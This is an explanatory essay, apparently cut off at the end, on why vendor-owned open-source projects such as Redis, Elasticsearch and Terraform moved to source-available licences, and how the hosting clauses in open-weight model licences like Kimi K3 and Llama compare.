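# Why open software projects close, and what that predicts for open-weight AI

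## What open source, source-available and open weights mean

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change, share and sell it for any purpose. Volunteers write much of it, but single companies own some of the most widely used databases and infrastructure tools. These companies give the code away and make money from services and paid versions. Since 2018 several of them, including MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, have moved new versions to licences that stop rivals from selling the software as a service. Some AI developers are now in a comparable position, because they publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and decide with each new model whether to do so again. People call both practices open, but the public receives quite different things from each.

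### Licences

Copyright covers code from the moment someone writes it, so others may not copy or change it without permission. An open licence gives everyone that permission in advance. The usual test of an open licence is *The Open Source Definition* (2006), ten criteria from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source licences. Such a licence may not require a royalty when someone sells the software, and it must allow changed versions. It also may not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. A licence that excludes only the owner's competitors is therefore still not open source.

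Open source licences fall into two families, permissive and copyleft. Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, have few conditions. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out in *Switching Open Software Terms* (2022) that most of the older ones have only one that matters, which is that each copy must include the copyright notice and licence terms. A company can take permissively licensed code, improve it and sell the result under closed terms. A copyleft licence rules out closed terms by requiring anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms.

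Under the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, someone who ships a modified Linux kernel must publish the changes, but someone who only runs a website on that kernel does not have to. The AGPL extends the duty to software that people use over a network. According to *OSS*, a 2025 essay by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, large internet companies strictly forbade the AGPL's use for fear of that wider duty.

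MongoDB wanted more protection than the AGPL gave its database, so in October 2018 it moved to a licence it had written itself, which the Open Source Initiative never approved. Elastic adopted the same licence as one of two options in January 2021, and Redis did the same in March 2024. Such licences are called source-available. Anyone can read the code and most people can use it, but some uses, usually competing ones, are prohibited. The key term is the hosting clause, which bars companies from offering the product as a service or requires them to pay or meet conditions first.

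### Vendor, host and fork: the case of Redis

Redis, which dates from 2009, is a data store that keeps its contents in a computer's memory so that applications can fetch them fast. Its vendor, the company that owns the project and earns most of its income from it, is also called Redis. Its hosts are companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft, which run the software on their own machines and sell access to it. While Redis was under the BSD licence, hosts could do this without paying the vendor.

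In *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing*, Redis (2024) complained that most commercial sales of its software went through the largest cloud providers, although Redis sponsored most of the development. From version 7.4 on, cloud providers that hosted the software would need an agreement with the company. Very little changed for other users, and a firm could still run Redis free of charge for its own purposes, including in production and across its subsidiaries. The company also admitted that the software was no longer open source by the accepted definition.

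Eight days after the 20 March announcement, the Linux Foundation (2024) presented a fork called Valkey in *Linux Foundation Launches Open Source Valkey Community*. A fork is a project that starts from a copy of another project's code and develops independently. Valkey started from Redis 7.2.4, kept the BSD licence, and had the backing of AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. Several former Redis contributors joined it. The fork needed a new name because the vendor's trademark rules bar other companies from using "Redis" in their product names.

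Valkey is doing well. *ValkeyConf 2026* (Pham, 2026) describes its busiest quarter yet for contributions, with no single company in charge, and Linuxiac's *Valkey 9.2 Released with Forkless Snapshots, Faster Sorted Sets* (2026) covers a major new version in November. Redict, a second fork, began in the same month as Valkey and from the same version of the code, under a copyleft licence. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reports that Redict has shut down. Its founder, Drew DeVault, said he could not build a lasting community once Valkey had succeeded and Redis had gone back to a copyleft licence. Both forks had the same legal right to the same code, so a difference in rights does not explain their different outcomes.

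### Why the old licence stays in force

Valkey could exist because relicensing does not change the terms of code already released. Mitchell (2023), in *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"*, observes that MongoDB, Elastic, Redis, HashiCorp and the rest all changed the terms for new work only. Copyright covers individual pieces of work, not a project as a whole. A new release therefore mixes old code, still under the old terms, with new code under the new terms, and a user needs permission for all of it. Someone could in theory extract the old code from the new release, but in practice people who dislike the new terms just return to the last version before the change. Redis told its users that they could do this indefinitely.

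Some open source licences explicitly prevent a vendor from withdrawing permission it has already given. The Apache License 2.0 grants rights that are "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and the GNU General Public License version 3 makes them irrevocable as long as the user keeps to the conditions. The MIT and BSD licences have no term on revocation, so general law applies, and under it an owner can normally withdraw a licence at will. But Mitchell argues that open licences nearly always come about through contracts, which one side cannot cancel at will, and that nobody could track down every copy anyway. He thinks revocation is "probably hard or even practically impossible", and so far vendors have not tried it. He wonders, though, whether a large company will one day send a revocation notice just to slow a competitor down.

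Who can *change* the licence on new versions depends on the existing licence. Anyone can put new terms on their own additions to a permissively licensed project. With a copyleft project, the vendor needs rights in everybody's contributions. It gets them through a contributor agreement, a contract that outside developers must accept before the vendor takes their code. Redis made one compulsory for all contributions when it relicensed, and kept it after returning to open source. DeVault says he steered Redict's users to Valkey because Redis could use the agreement to close the project again.

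The old licence protects only the version that existed on the day of the change. Bugs and security holes accumulate in that version while other software changes around it. Mitchell concludes that a licence change takes fuller effect as the old version decays. Redis promised critical security patches for its BSD releases only until version 9.0 of its new edition came out. After that, users who wanted to stay on open terms would depend on somebody maintaining a fork.

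### What a trained model consists of

People write a program line by line, but a model comes out of a process that leaves behind several separate things, each of which the developer can publish or keep private.

A model's architecture specifies which operations happen in which order and how many adjustable numbers they involve. The weights are those numbers. They start out more or less random. The training code repeatedly runs training data through the architecture, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. When training stops, the weights hold the result, so people can use the model without the training data or training code. They need only the architecture, the weights and some inference code, which is the software that feeds in a question and reads out an answer. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists 17 components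 in all, including evaluation data, documentation and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

A user who has a model's weights can run the model on private hardware, examine its internals, train it further (fine-tuning) and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that releasing weights is irreversible, because a developer cannot recall a file that others have already downloaded. However, an undated Open Source Initiative explainer on open weights notes that the weights do not let outsiders reproduce the model's development, audit the data behind it, or trace where in training a bias came in.

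Model weights partly resemble a compiled program, the machine-readable file that a company ships when it keeps its source code secret. Neither file reveals how its maker produced it. But compiled programs are awkward to alter, whereas developers ordinarily modify models by fine-tuning the weights directly. Training data is also not quite equivalent to source code. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts AI models with the Linux kernel, which anyone can rebuild reliably from its source, while even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run exactly.

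The legal position of old releases is also less settled for models than for code. Nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position. Some developers use their own terms, which reserve more control than a software licence would. Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, says in the lecture *Open Language Models* that the terms of Google's first three Gemma generations let the company restrict use remotely, and that courts have tested few such terms. So the permission to use an old model may be weaker than the permission to use an old version of Redis, even though copies of both are equally hard to recall.

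### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Their licences vary widely. DeepSeek uses MIT and Qwen uses Apache 2.0, while Kimi K3 has what is in effect a hosting clause, which requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue.

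A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. Lambert counts EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo among these, and places NVIDIA's Nemotron somewhere in between because NVIDIA releases much but not all of the data. New ones keep appearing. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a model trained on AMD chips and released with checkpoints from every major stage, the data mixtures and the training code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from Switzerland, comes with openly downloadable training datasets and the full training code, though users must accept a usage policy before downloading the weights.

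Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, the only version so far, requires developers to release three things on open terms: the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must share the training data they legally can, but need only describe the rest. Critics wanted the definition to require all the data, arguing that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without it. The Initiative answered that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields like medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing records.

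The definition is strict about licence terms, though. Lambert lists BLOOM, a large community-built model, as fully open, but the initiative's volunteers judged that it would probably pass only if its makers changed the licence. Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases since then, none of which came with the data recipe that the definition requires.

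### Four ways to close

A producer that wants to give away less has several options. In rising order of what an outsider loses, they are:

1. Restrict the licence of new versions. The code or weights still come out, but some users, usually hosts, need permission.
2. Delay release, so that the public gets each version some time after paying customers do.
3. Keep the best version back and publish a weaker one.
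4. Stop releasing.

Software vendors mostly took the first. They had also long practised a mild form of the third, called open core, in which the main program is free and the vendor sells add-ons under a commercial licence. Before 2024, Redis did something similar by putting its advanced features in a separate package under a more restrictive licence. Writing as head of the company, Trollope (2025) says in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the split slowed work on the core product.

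AI labs have used all four. Kimi K3's revenue threshold is an example of the first. The evidence for delay is less clear, but Mozilla's September 2026 chart of the leading models has a category for weights "promised, not shipped", which could mean anything from a short lag to a broken promise. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its main GPT models behind a paid interface. Mozilla also notes that a major US lab "returned" to open weights in the summer of 2026, which implies that it had stopped releasing them.

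The differences matter a great deal to people who want to study a model rather than sell it. A hosting clause barely affects them, except perhaps those who lack the hardware to run a large model and have to rent it from a host. Delay means they work on older systems, and they lose access to the newest ones if a lab holds back its best model or stops publishing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists enabling safety research among the benefits of downloadable weights. That benefit is fairly safe under the first kind of closing but not under the other three, and the software record consists largely of the first kind. What does that record predict about the labs' release policy, and what would that policy mean for safety researchers outside the labs?

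## Why software vendors close their projects

Relicensing usually starts with worries about money. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, describes how these lead to a new licence and sometimes to a fork. A vendor gets most or all of its revenue from one project, and other companies, often large hosts, sell the same software to the same customers. Investors decide that the vendor should earn more from a product it paid to develop, and the vendor changes the licence so that rivals can no longer sell it freely. Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors relicensed between 2018 and late 2024. She studied three closely: Redis, Elastic's search engine Elasticsearch, and Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud infrastructure.

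### Dependence on one product

A vendor that gives its main product away has to turn some of its free users into paying customers. The computer scientist Dirk Riehle (2023) writes in *The Future of the Open Source Definition* that vendors discovered in the early 2000s how well open source attracts potential customers, because anyone can start using the product without buying it. Few of those users ever pay. When MongoDB (2018) announced its new licence, it reported over 40 million downloads and over 7,400 customers, roughly one customer for every 5,400 downloads. Customers increasingly buy the vendor's own cloud service, as Riehle notes elsewhere, and the hosts sell the same service.

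Vendors used to protect themselves from competitors by publishing their code under a strict copyleft licence and selling a commercial licence to any company that did not want to share its own code in return. *Commercial open source in the cloud* (Riehle, 2018) warned that this might not work against cloud providers. They do not distribute the software, so the GPL does not require them to share their code, and MongoDB complained that some organisations were testing the boundaries even of the AGPL.

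### What the vendors said about hosts

Hosts also have advantages that a vendor cannot easily match. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) points out that AWS can profit from a program without owning it, because it combines the code with hosting, integration, support and scale. A customer who already rents servers from AWS can add a database there without dealing with another supplier.

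Three of the four vendors made this their main complaint. MongoDB's chief technology officer said it was too easy for cloud vendors to "capture all of the value" of a successful project while giving little back. MongoDB contrasted this with the roughly $300 million it had spent on research and development over ten years. Redis objected that most commercial sales of its software went through the largest hosts. Its marketing chief, Keith Messick, told ITPro that a major US company had just found out it had been using Redis for years and paying Google for it (*Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*, 2024).

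Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* (2021) explains the supposed harm most directly, saying that hosts who sell the product without contributing divert money that the vendor would have reinvested in it. But a second post from the same month, *Amazon: NOT OK*, is mostly about one company's behaviour. Amazon had named its 2015 product "Amazon Elasticsearch Service", which Elastic considered a plain trademark violation and had taken to court. Elastic also believed that Amazon's version contained code copied from its commercial features. But it said it worked well with Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Tencent. The new licence was therefore partly a way to fight a dispute with a single host, and Elastic said it would rather build products than litigate.

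HashiCorp's case suggests that a rival can be a problem for a vendor without being a cloud giant, or even bigger than the vendor. In its August 2023 announcement, HashiCorp praised its close partnerships with cloud providers but complained about "other vendors" that used its code commercially "without providing material contributions back". It said it invested tens of millions of dollars a year in its open source products. Its co-founder Armon Dadgar told Runtime that, given these companies' incentives, he did not think asking them politely would change anything.

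### Pressure from investors

Investor pressure is the least documented part of Foster's account. None of the four companies gave it as a reason, and in Elastic's case Foster writes only that people commonly believe it drives such decisions. The best circumstantial evidence comes from HashiCorp. According to ITPro's *HashiCorp prioritizes its business with BSL license switch* (2023), the company's share price fell substantially in June 2023 after it published quarterly results. It had cut 8% of its staff and lowered its revenue forecast for the year. HashiCorp changed its licence two months after the share price fell. The timing suggests investor pressure, but managers who saw the same figures might have changed the licence without any push from shareholders.

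Riehle (2023), in *Let's celebrate relicensing from an open source to a proprietary license*, gives a more general reason to expect such pressure. Venture capital funds much of this software early on, and the investors eventually want a return. He argues that the public gains from this arrangement even when the vendor later closes the project, because investors pay to find out whether a product can be built and whether anyone wants it, which volunteers would do more slowly or not at all. Without venture capital, he says, there would have been no Terraform, and so no open fork of it.

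Some owners have closed projects when hosts were not the main problem. Foster and Germonprez describe how the software company Perforce, after acquiring the configuration tool Puppet, slowed public releases of its code until the open version was several releases behind the commercial one. Puppet's free version had always competed with the paid edition, and outside consultants competed with the company's own services. In August 2025 Broadcom began to require a subscription for up-to-date Bitnami images, which are ready-to-run packages of popular programs, although the source code stayed open. Both changes mainly burdened ordinary users rather than cloud providers. Competition from hosts therefore seems to add to the pressure for revenue, but owners can close a project under that pressure even without such competition.

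### Why relicensing comes late

Amazon had been selling Elasticsearch for more than five years when Elastic changed the licence, and Redis was 15 years old when its vendor did the same. Riehle explains the delay by arguing that a vendor relicenses when it needs the goodwill of open source "less urgently than before". A young product needs people to try it, and an open licence removes one obstacle. Once the vendor has shown that the product works and that the wider market wants it, profit matters more to the company than goodwill.

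Elastic and Redis both had some reason to think that most users did not care much about the licence. By Elastic's own figures, more than 90% of new downloads before it relicensed were already of a version under the company's source-available licence. Redis reported that more than half of downloads from its website, for version 6 and later, were of a package that included source-available features. Elastic's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the source-available version was the default download and many people probably never considered the alternative.

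One critic, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, calls this sequence the "rights ratchet", in which a company lets open source create a market for its product and makes the product proprietary once it has enough customers. Riehle doesn't dispute the sequence, but he thinks complaints would be justified only if the company had promised to stay open forever and had put altruism above profit. Redis did at least make that promise. Foster notes that in 2018 the company published a post saying its core project would always remain under the BSD licence. Users who relied on that post had more reason to complain than Riehle allows.

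In *The new coming relicensing scare?*, Riehle (2025) reports from his interviews that some vendors now plan to stay with open source and compete on trademarks, quality and speed. Others use a licence that bars competitors from the start, so they never have to withdraw rights they have already granted. Riehle's 2023 claim that the eventual relicensing of vendor-owned projects was "a foregone conclusion" now seems too strong.

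### When relicensing pays

The vendor's decision can be written as an inequality. Let M be the value of the whole market for the software while it is open, including what hosts earn, and let s be the vendor's share. After relicensing the market is worth M′ and the vendor's share is s′. M′ is normally smaller than M, because some users avoid software that is no longer open source, and s′ is larger than s, because hosts must pay or leave. If a fork then takes a fraction f of the restricted market, relicensing pays when

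s′ × M′ × (1 − f) > s × M

This assumes the vendor keeps the same share of whatever remains after the fork. The numbers below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Decision | Market left | Vendor's share | Vendor's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Relicense, no fork | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Relicense, fork takes a third | 53.3 | 30% | 16 |

The vendor gains 4 if nobody forks the project and loses 4 if a fork takes a third of the market. It breaks even if the fork takes a sixth. The vendor has to decide before it knows what will happen, so it has to guess how likely a successful fork is. With these figures, closing the project produces a gain on average if that chance is below one half.

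The product maturity that Riehle describes affects the size of M′. Suppose the same vendor had relicensed much earlier, when half of its potential users would have gone elsewhere. It would then have had 30% of a market of 50, or 15, and would have done better to stay open even if no fork was likely. As the product becomes established, fewer users leave over the licence, and at some point closing becomes the better choice.

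Of the roughly 18 relicensed projects in Foster's count, five had a fork that lasted, and those five came from only three vendors' licence changes. This overall rate is a poor guide to any one vendor's risk, which is probably highest for vendors with the most to gain from a hosting clause. Hosts that earn a lot from a program give its vendor the strongest motive to relicense, and they also have the strongest motive to pay for a fork. Riehle expects that if the product is valuable, other companies, usually led by the big cloud providers, will take the last open version and continue developing it.

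Customers can sometimes leave without a fork, too. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) reports that MongoDB's relicensing did not lead to one. But AWS sells DocumentDB, a MongoDB-compatible database service. In the inequality, f should include everything customers can switch to, not just copies of the vendor's code.

### Who is able to relicense

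Companies profit from hosting many open source projects, and most of these projects could not relicense even if some of their developers wanted to. Foster writes that a vendor can relicense a project only if it controls the project's governance and has the necessary legal rights, for example through signed contributor agreements.

Such an agreement does not have to transfer ownership. In *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, DeVault (2021) points out that Elasticsearch's 1,573 contributors kept the copyright in their work but gave Elastic a licence to distribute it without restriction. That licence was enough to let Elastic close the project. DeVault, who later started the Redict fork, believes that Elastic intended this from the beginning.

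Redis shows that control over the project can matter more than the agreement. Its older code was under a permissive licence, so the company could relicense without such an agreement. It needed the power to decide what the next official release would be. DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license* (2025) reports that two of the project's five core team members worked for hosts: Madelyn Olson at AWS and Zhao Zhao at Alibaba Cloud. These seats did not give the hosts a veto. Olson said the change was "very unexpected" and that the company was very apologetic about removing her as a maintainer.

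No single company can normally close a project that belongs to a foundation. Foundations do use contributor agreements. According to Riehle, they invented them to hold all the rights in one place, for instance so that they could represent the software in court. Unlike vendors, however, foundations do not take contributions private. When HashiCorp relicensed, critics contrasted it with Kubernetes and PostgreSQL, two widely used projects that are run by communities and have kept approved open source licences, even though companies make money from them.

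Foundation ownership does not fully protect users. Linkerd, a tool for managing traffic between programs, belongs to a foundation, but all its maintainers worked for one vendor, Buoyant. In February 2024 Buoyant announced that it would stop providing the stable, ready-to-run releases for free. This was milder than relicensing because the licence and source code stayed open, but users who relied on those releases now had to pay or build their own. Foster and Germonprez therefore advise organisations to look for projects whose maintainers work for several different employers, and to be wary of contributor agreements.

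### Do hosts take without giving?

All four vendors said that companies were profiting from their software without doing enough of the work. *Are cloud providers exploiting open-source?* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this complaint in an exploratory study of the Redis licence change. Foster's data allow a comparison across projects. She identified who employed each project's regular contributors and counted their commits (individual submitted changes) and the lines of code they added. The table covers the year before each relicensing.

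| Project | Commits by vendor's staff | Lines added by vendor's staff | Regular outside contributors | Their commits | Their lines added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 92% | 96% | 3 | 1% | under 1% |
| Terraform | 82% | 93% | 2 | 1% | under 1% |
| Redis | 28% | 80% | 12 | 54% | 12% |

*Regular contributors made at least ten commits to Elasticsearch, or at least five to Terraform or Redis. Occasional contributors account for the rest.*

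The complaint is accurate for Elasticsearch and Terraform, at least with regard to code. Terraform's two regular outside contributors added a combined 84 lines in a year. None of the developers of its fork had contributed to Terraform before, although many worked for companies that built products around it. It is less clear who was at fault. Riehle observes that vendors typically get few contributions because developers dislike signing over their rights and because vendors keep their plans secret from competitors. Adam Jacob, the head of another software company, told ITPro that HashiCorp had failed to develop a broad community and was left with extracting as much money as it could.

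The complaint that hosts contribute nothing is much weaker for Redis. Outsiders made almost twice as many commits as the company's staff, and some of them worked for Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, which are all hosts. Redis's staff added far more lines, so the company could fairly say that it had written most of the new code that year, though Foster notes that a few very large changes inflated that figure.

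A host's arrival may even attract contributors. *How platform owner entry affects open source contribution?* (Li, 2025) used the phased introduction of Amazon's Elasticsearch service as a natural experiment. It compared changes in contributions among developers the service had already reached with changes among those it had not yet reached, to cancel out trends affecting everyone. Existing contributors gave less after Amazon entered, but more new people joined and new contributors did more, so contributions rose overall. The mix of contributors and the kind of work they did also changed.

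This is good evidence that a host does not drive outside developers away. It matters less for the vendor's finances, because the growth began from a low level. More than five years after Amazon entered, regular outside contributors still wrote less than 1% of new Elasticsearch code.

The vendors mainly reply that contributions, though welcome, do not pay for development. Matt Asay, a columnist who has worked for MongoDB, wrote during the Redis dispute that AWS had taken "plump profits" from its Redis service for years. Tech Monitor cites an estimate that AWS earned $100 million in 2018 from its top 100 Elasticsearch customers alone. Messick argued that the only important question is how much Amazon and Google earn from reselling open source software, and he doubted they would ever answer it.

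He has a point, since outside bug fixes don't bring in money to pay a vendor's engineers. But outside contributions save the vendor some work, and relicensing can end them. Elastic and HashiCorp had almost no regular outside contributors. Redis had twelve, and all of them stopped contributing regularly within six months of the license change. Most moved to Valkey, which gave Redis's new competitor developers who already knew the code.

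## How restrictive licences work, for software and for models

A vendor that wants hosts to pay needs a licence that stops them from using its software for free without driving away ordinary users. Two invented companies show how the licences differ. The first, an insurer with $600 million in annual revenue, runs a database on its own servers to handle claims. The second, a host with $100 million in annual revenue, sells access to the same database. Under MIT or Apache 2.0, both can use the database as they like if they keep the copyright and licence notices.

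### Software licences

MongoDB's Server Side Public License (SSPL) is the AGPL with one section replaced, as the law firm Goodwin's *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024) explains. The AGPL requires a host that has modified the program to offer its users the modified source code. The SSPL also applies to unmodified versions, and it requires the host to publish every program a customer would need to run a copy of the whole service, including the host's own tools for jobs such as backup and monitoring. Hosting remains legal, but Goodwin thinks many hosts will ask for a commercial licence rather than risk having to disclose their own code. The insurer doesn't offer the database to anyone else, so it has nothing to publish.

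The Elastic License 2.0 does not require users to share their code, but it forbids them to offer a substantial part of the software's features to others as a hosted or managed service. An insurer that runs the software for its own business can alter it and keep the changes private, while a company that hosts it for customers needs a separate deal with Elastic. The Redis Source Available License, version 2, treats both companies the same way but also restricts distribution. Elastic's hosting clause does not prevent a company from shipping the software inside a product that customers install themselves, whereas Redis's licence forbids this if the product gives customers access to the software's functions.

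Elastic and Redis each offered the SSPL as an alternative, so a host could still sell their products if it published its service code. Both have since added the AGPL, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Under the AGPL, a host can sell either product if it shares its changes to the program.

The Business Source License (BSL), which MariaDB wrote in 2016, lets the vendor set some of its terms. By default, anyone may copy, change and redistribute the code, but nobody may use it in production, meaning for real work rather than testing. Even the insurer would have to pay to process claims with it. Vendors can loosen this restriction with an "additional use grant". HashiCorp's grant allows production use unless the user hosts or embeds the product to compete with HashiCorp. ArcticDB's grant, quoted in *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), allows everything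 except a commercial service in which outside customers create their own database tables. Grants like these permit the insurer's use of the software but not the host's.

Because each vendor writes its own grant, two products under the BSL can have quite different terms. "Compete" is also a vague word. The founders of OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, complained that users could not be sure whether HashiCorp would regard them as competitors.

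### Change dates and delayed open source

Each BSL release has a change date, no more than four years after publication, when it moves to an open-source licence that the vendor has named in advance. In Goodwin's example, a vendor publishes version 1.0 on 1 January 2024 with a three-year delay, so that version becomes open source on 1 January 2027. Version 1.1, published on 1 June 2024, follows on 1 June 2027. The newest open-source version is therefore about as old as the delay. Schoen and colleagues list 16 well-known projects under the BSL, of which eight have a four-year delay and four have a three-year delay.

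The host gains little from this. It can sell a version that is three or four years old, but the vendor's later security fixes belong to newer releases with later change dates. A change date also doesn't commit the vendor to anything for future versions. Cockroach Labs, which had used the BSL for its database since 2019, announced in 2024 that it would move to its own source-available licence.

Some users have obtained a firmer promise. KDE, a free desktop environment, depends on Qt, a toolkit owned by a company. A KDE non-profit has signed contracts with Qt's successive owners that require them to release each version on open terms within 12 months. Under the original agreement, a foundation could also publish Qt under the BSD licence if the owner largely stopped developing it for more than a year.

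Sentry, whose donation helped to fund the study by Schoen and colleagues, used the BSL until it grew dissatisfied with how much the usage grants varied between vendors. In November 2023 it published the Functional Source License, which sets the same terms for every vendor. For two years after a version is released, users may do almost anything with it except offer a service that competes with the vendor's. The version then becomes available under MIT or Apache 2.0.

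Delayed release is older than cloud hosting. Around 1998, the developer of Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, began to publish new versions under a licence that barred commercial redistribution, then released them under the GPL after about a year. The owners dropped the delay in 2006 because it made little difference to sales. Their paying customers wanted to avoid the GPL's duty to share code, and the GPL version carried that duty whenever it came out. By contrast, 14 of the 16 BSL projects convert to Apache 2.0, which has no such duty. A host that can wait will eventually get the code it wants for free, so BSL vendors depend on customers needing the current version.

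### Why the Open Source Initiative rejects these licences

The Elastic and Redis licences violate the Open Source Definition's ban on discrimination because they exclude a line of business. The BSL and the Functional Source License violate it for the same reason, but each version released under them becomes open source after its change date.

The SSPL is a harder case because it excludes nobody outright. The Initiative's review did not accept it as open source, but some supporters argue that it meets the criteria. They can point out that the AGPL, which the Initiative did approve, also places a special duty on people who offer software over a network. But the AGPL requires only the source of the program itself, while the SSPL requires hosting businesses to publish other software that they wrote separately. Few hosts could accept that, so in practice the SSPL comes close to banning hosting.

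### Model licences

Some models have ordinary permissive licences, which set the same terms for an insurer as for a hosting company. Many developers have instead written their own licences, with terms that often depend on the user's size.

Meta's Llama licences, starting with Llama 2 in 2023, require a company to ask permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. A company that passes the threshold later keeps its rights. Only a handful of technology companies were that large, so the insurer and the host can both use Llama. But the programmer Willison (2026), who tracks such terms on his blog, thought by April 2025 that the licence had become a liability for Llama. Good alternatives existed by then, and a small restriction could be enough to make people choose one.

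Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. A company must display the name "Kimi K2" in any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies can host the model without an agreement with Moonshot. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* classes the licence as permissive, while RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* says it is not open source, despite the MIT name.

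Kimi K3's licence, a year later, targets companies that host models. Under the clause that Willison quotes, a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. K2's $20 million threshold was a monthly figure for a single product, while K3's is annual and appears to count everything the corporate group earns. Such a company needs the agreement before it makes any commercial use of K3. Read literally, this means a conglomerate with a small hosting business could not use K3 for its own customer support without that agreement.

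The insurer can run K3 freely, but the host must sign an agreement with Moonshot. According to the blog Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above the threshold. Even so, seven providers were already selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The agreements may discourage undercutting, though equal prices could have other causes.

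Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max combines the two approaches. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it requires companies to credit the model at the same user and revenue thresholds as K2's licence, and hosts with more than $50 million in annual revenue need a separate licence. Makers of coding assistants with revenue above that level also need one, although they sell an application rather than access to the model. An earlier Qwen licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, required any commercial user with over 100 million monthly users to get permission, whatever its business.

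Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open also has a hosting clause. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that hosts need a separate agreement once their gross revenue exceeds $20 million within 12 months. Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing, but their products must show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. The licence also prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses, so it would fail the Open Source Definition even without the hosting clause. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms" and lists seven platforms that offered the model from the first day, including Together AI, Fireworks and Groq.

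Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, withdraws all rights from any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. The insurer, at $50 million a month, therefore may not use the model even privately, while the host, at about $8 million, may sell it. The insurer cannot get round this by buying access from the host, because the restriction applies whoever supplies the model. The *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (ScanCode LicenseDB, 2026), which covers MiniMax's M2.7 model, requires written permission for any commercial use, so both companies would have to ask for it.

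Distillation clauses target companies that would train a rival model on another model's outputs. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred users from improving other language models this way. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed it if the new model's name began with "Llama". Kimi K2's licence contains no such restriction, but a host can add its own conditions. Databricks's terms for hosted Kimi models forbid customers to use the models or their outputs to build a competitor.

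| Licence | Clause aimed at hosts | Clause aimed at large users | Clause aimed at distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and later | None | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users at release | New model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Kimi K2 | None | Must display the name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month | None |
| Kimi K3 | Agreement needed above $20 million a year | – | – |
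| Qwen3.8-Max | Licence needed above $50 million a year, also for coding assistants | Must credit the model above 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month | – |
| Muse Spark Open | Agreement needed above $20 million a year | – | – |
| Devstral 2 | – | No rights above $20 million a month | – |
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | None | None | None |

*A dash means that published accounts of the licence mention no such term.*

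Three of these developers use a permissive licence for a smaller model and restrict the larger one. Alibaba released a model with 27 billion parameters (another word for weights) under Apache 2.0 and restricted the 2.4-trillion-parameter Max, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* describes a similar choice at Meta, where the Apache-licensed Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Mistral put the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0 and restricted the 123-billion-parameter version. This makes commercial sense because many companies can run a small model themselves and have less need of a hosting company. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so most users need a hosting company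 to run it.

Accounts of these model licences mention nothing like a change date. A change date would also be much less useful for a model than for software. A company may still want a four-year-old database, but a model that old is far behind the newest ones, so its conversion to Apache 2.0 would mostly interest historians and researchers.

### Does copyright cover weights?

Restrictive software licences rely on copyright, which an owner can enforce against anyone who copies the code, even someone who never agreed to the licence. It is unclear whether developers hold copyright in model weights. Copyright protects human authorship, and a training program sets the weights. But people choose the data, architecture and training method, and a court might find enough authorship in those choices. RedMonk observes that open-source licences also rely on copyright, so they could not be used for weights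 if copyright does not apply.

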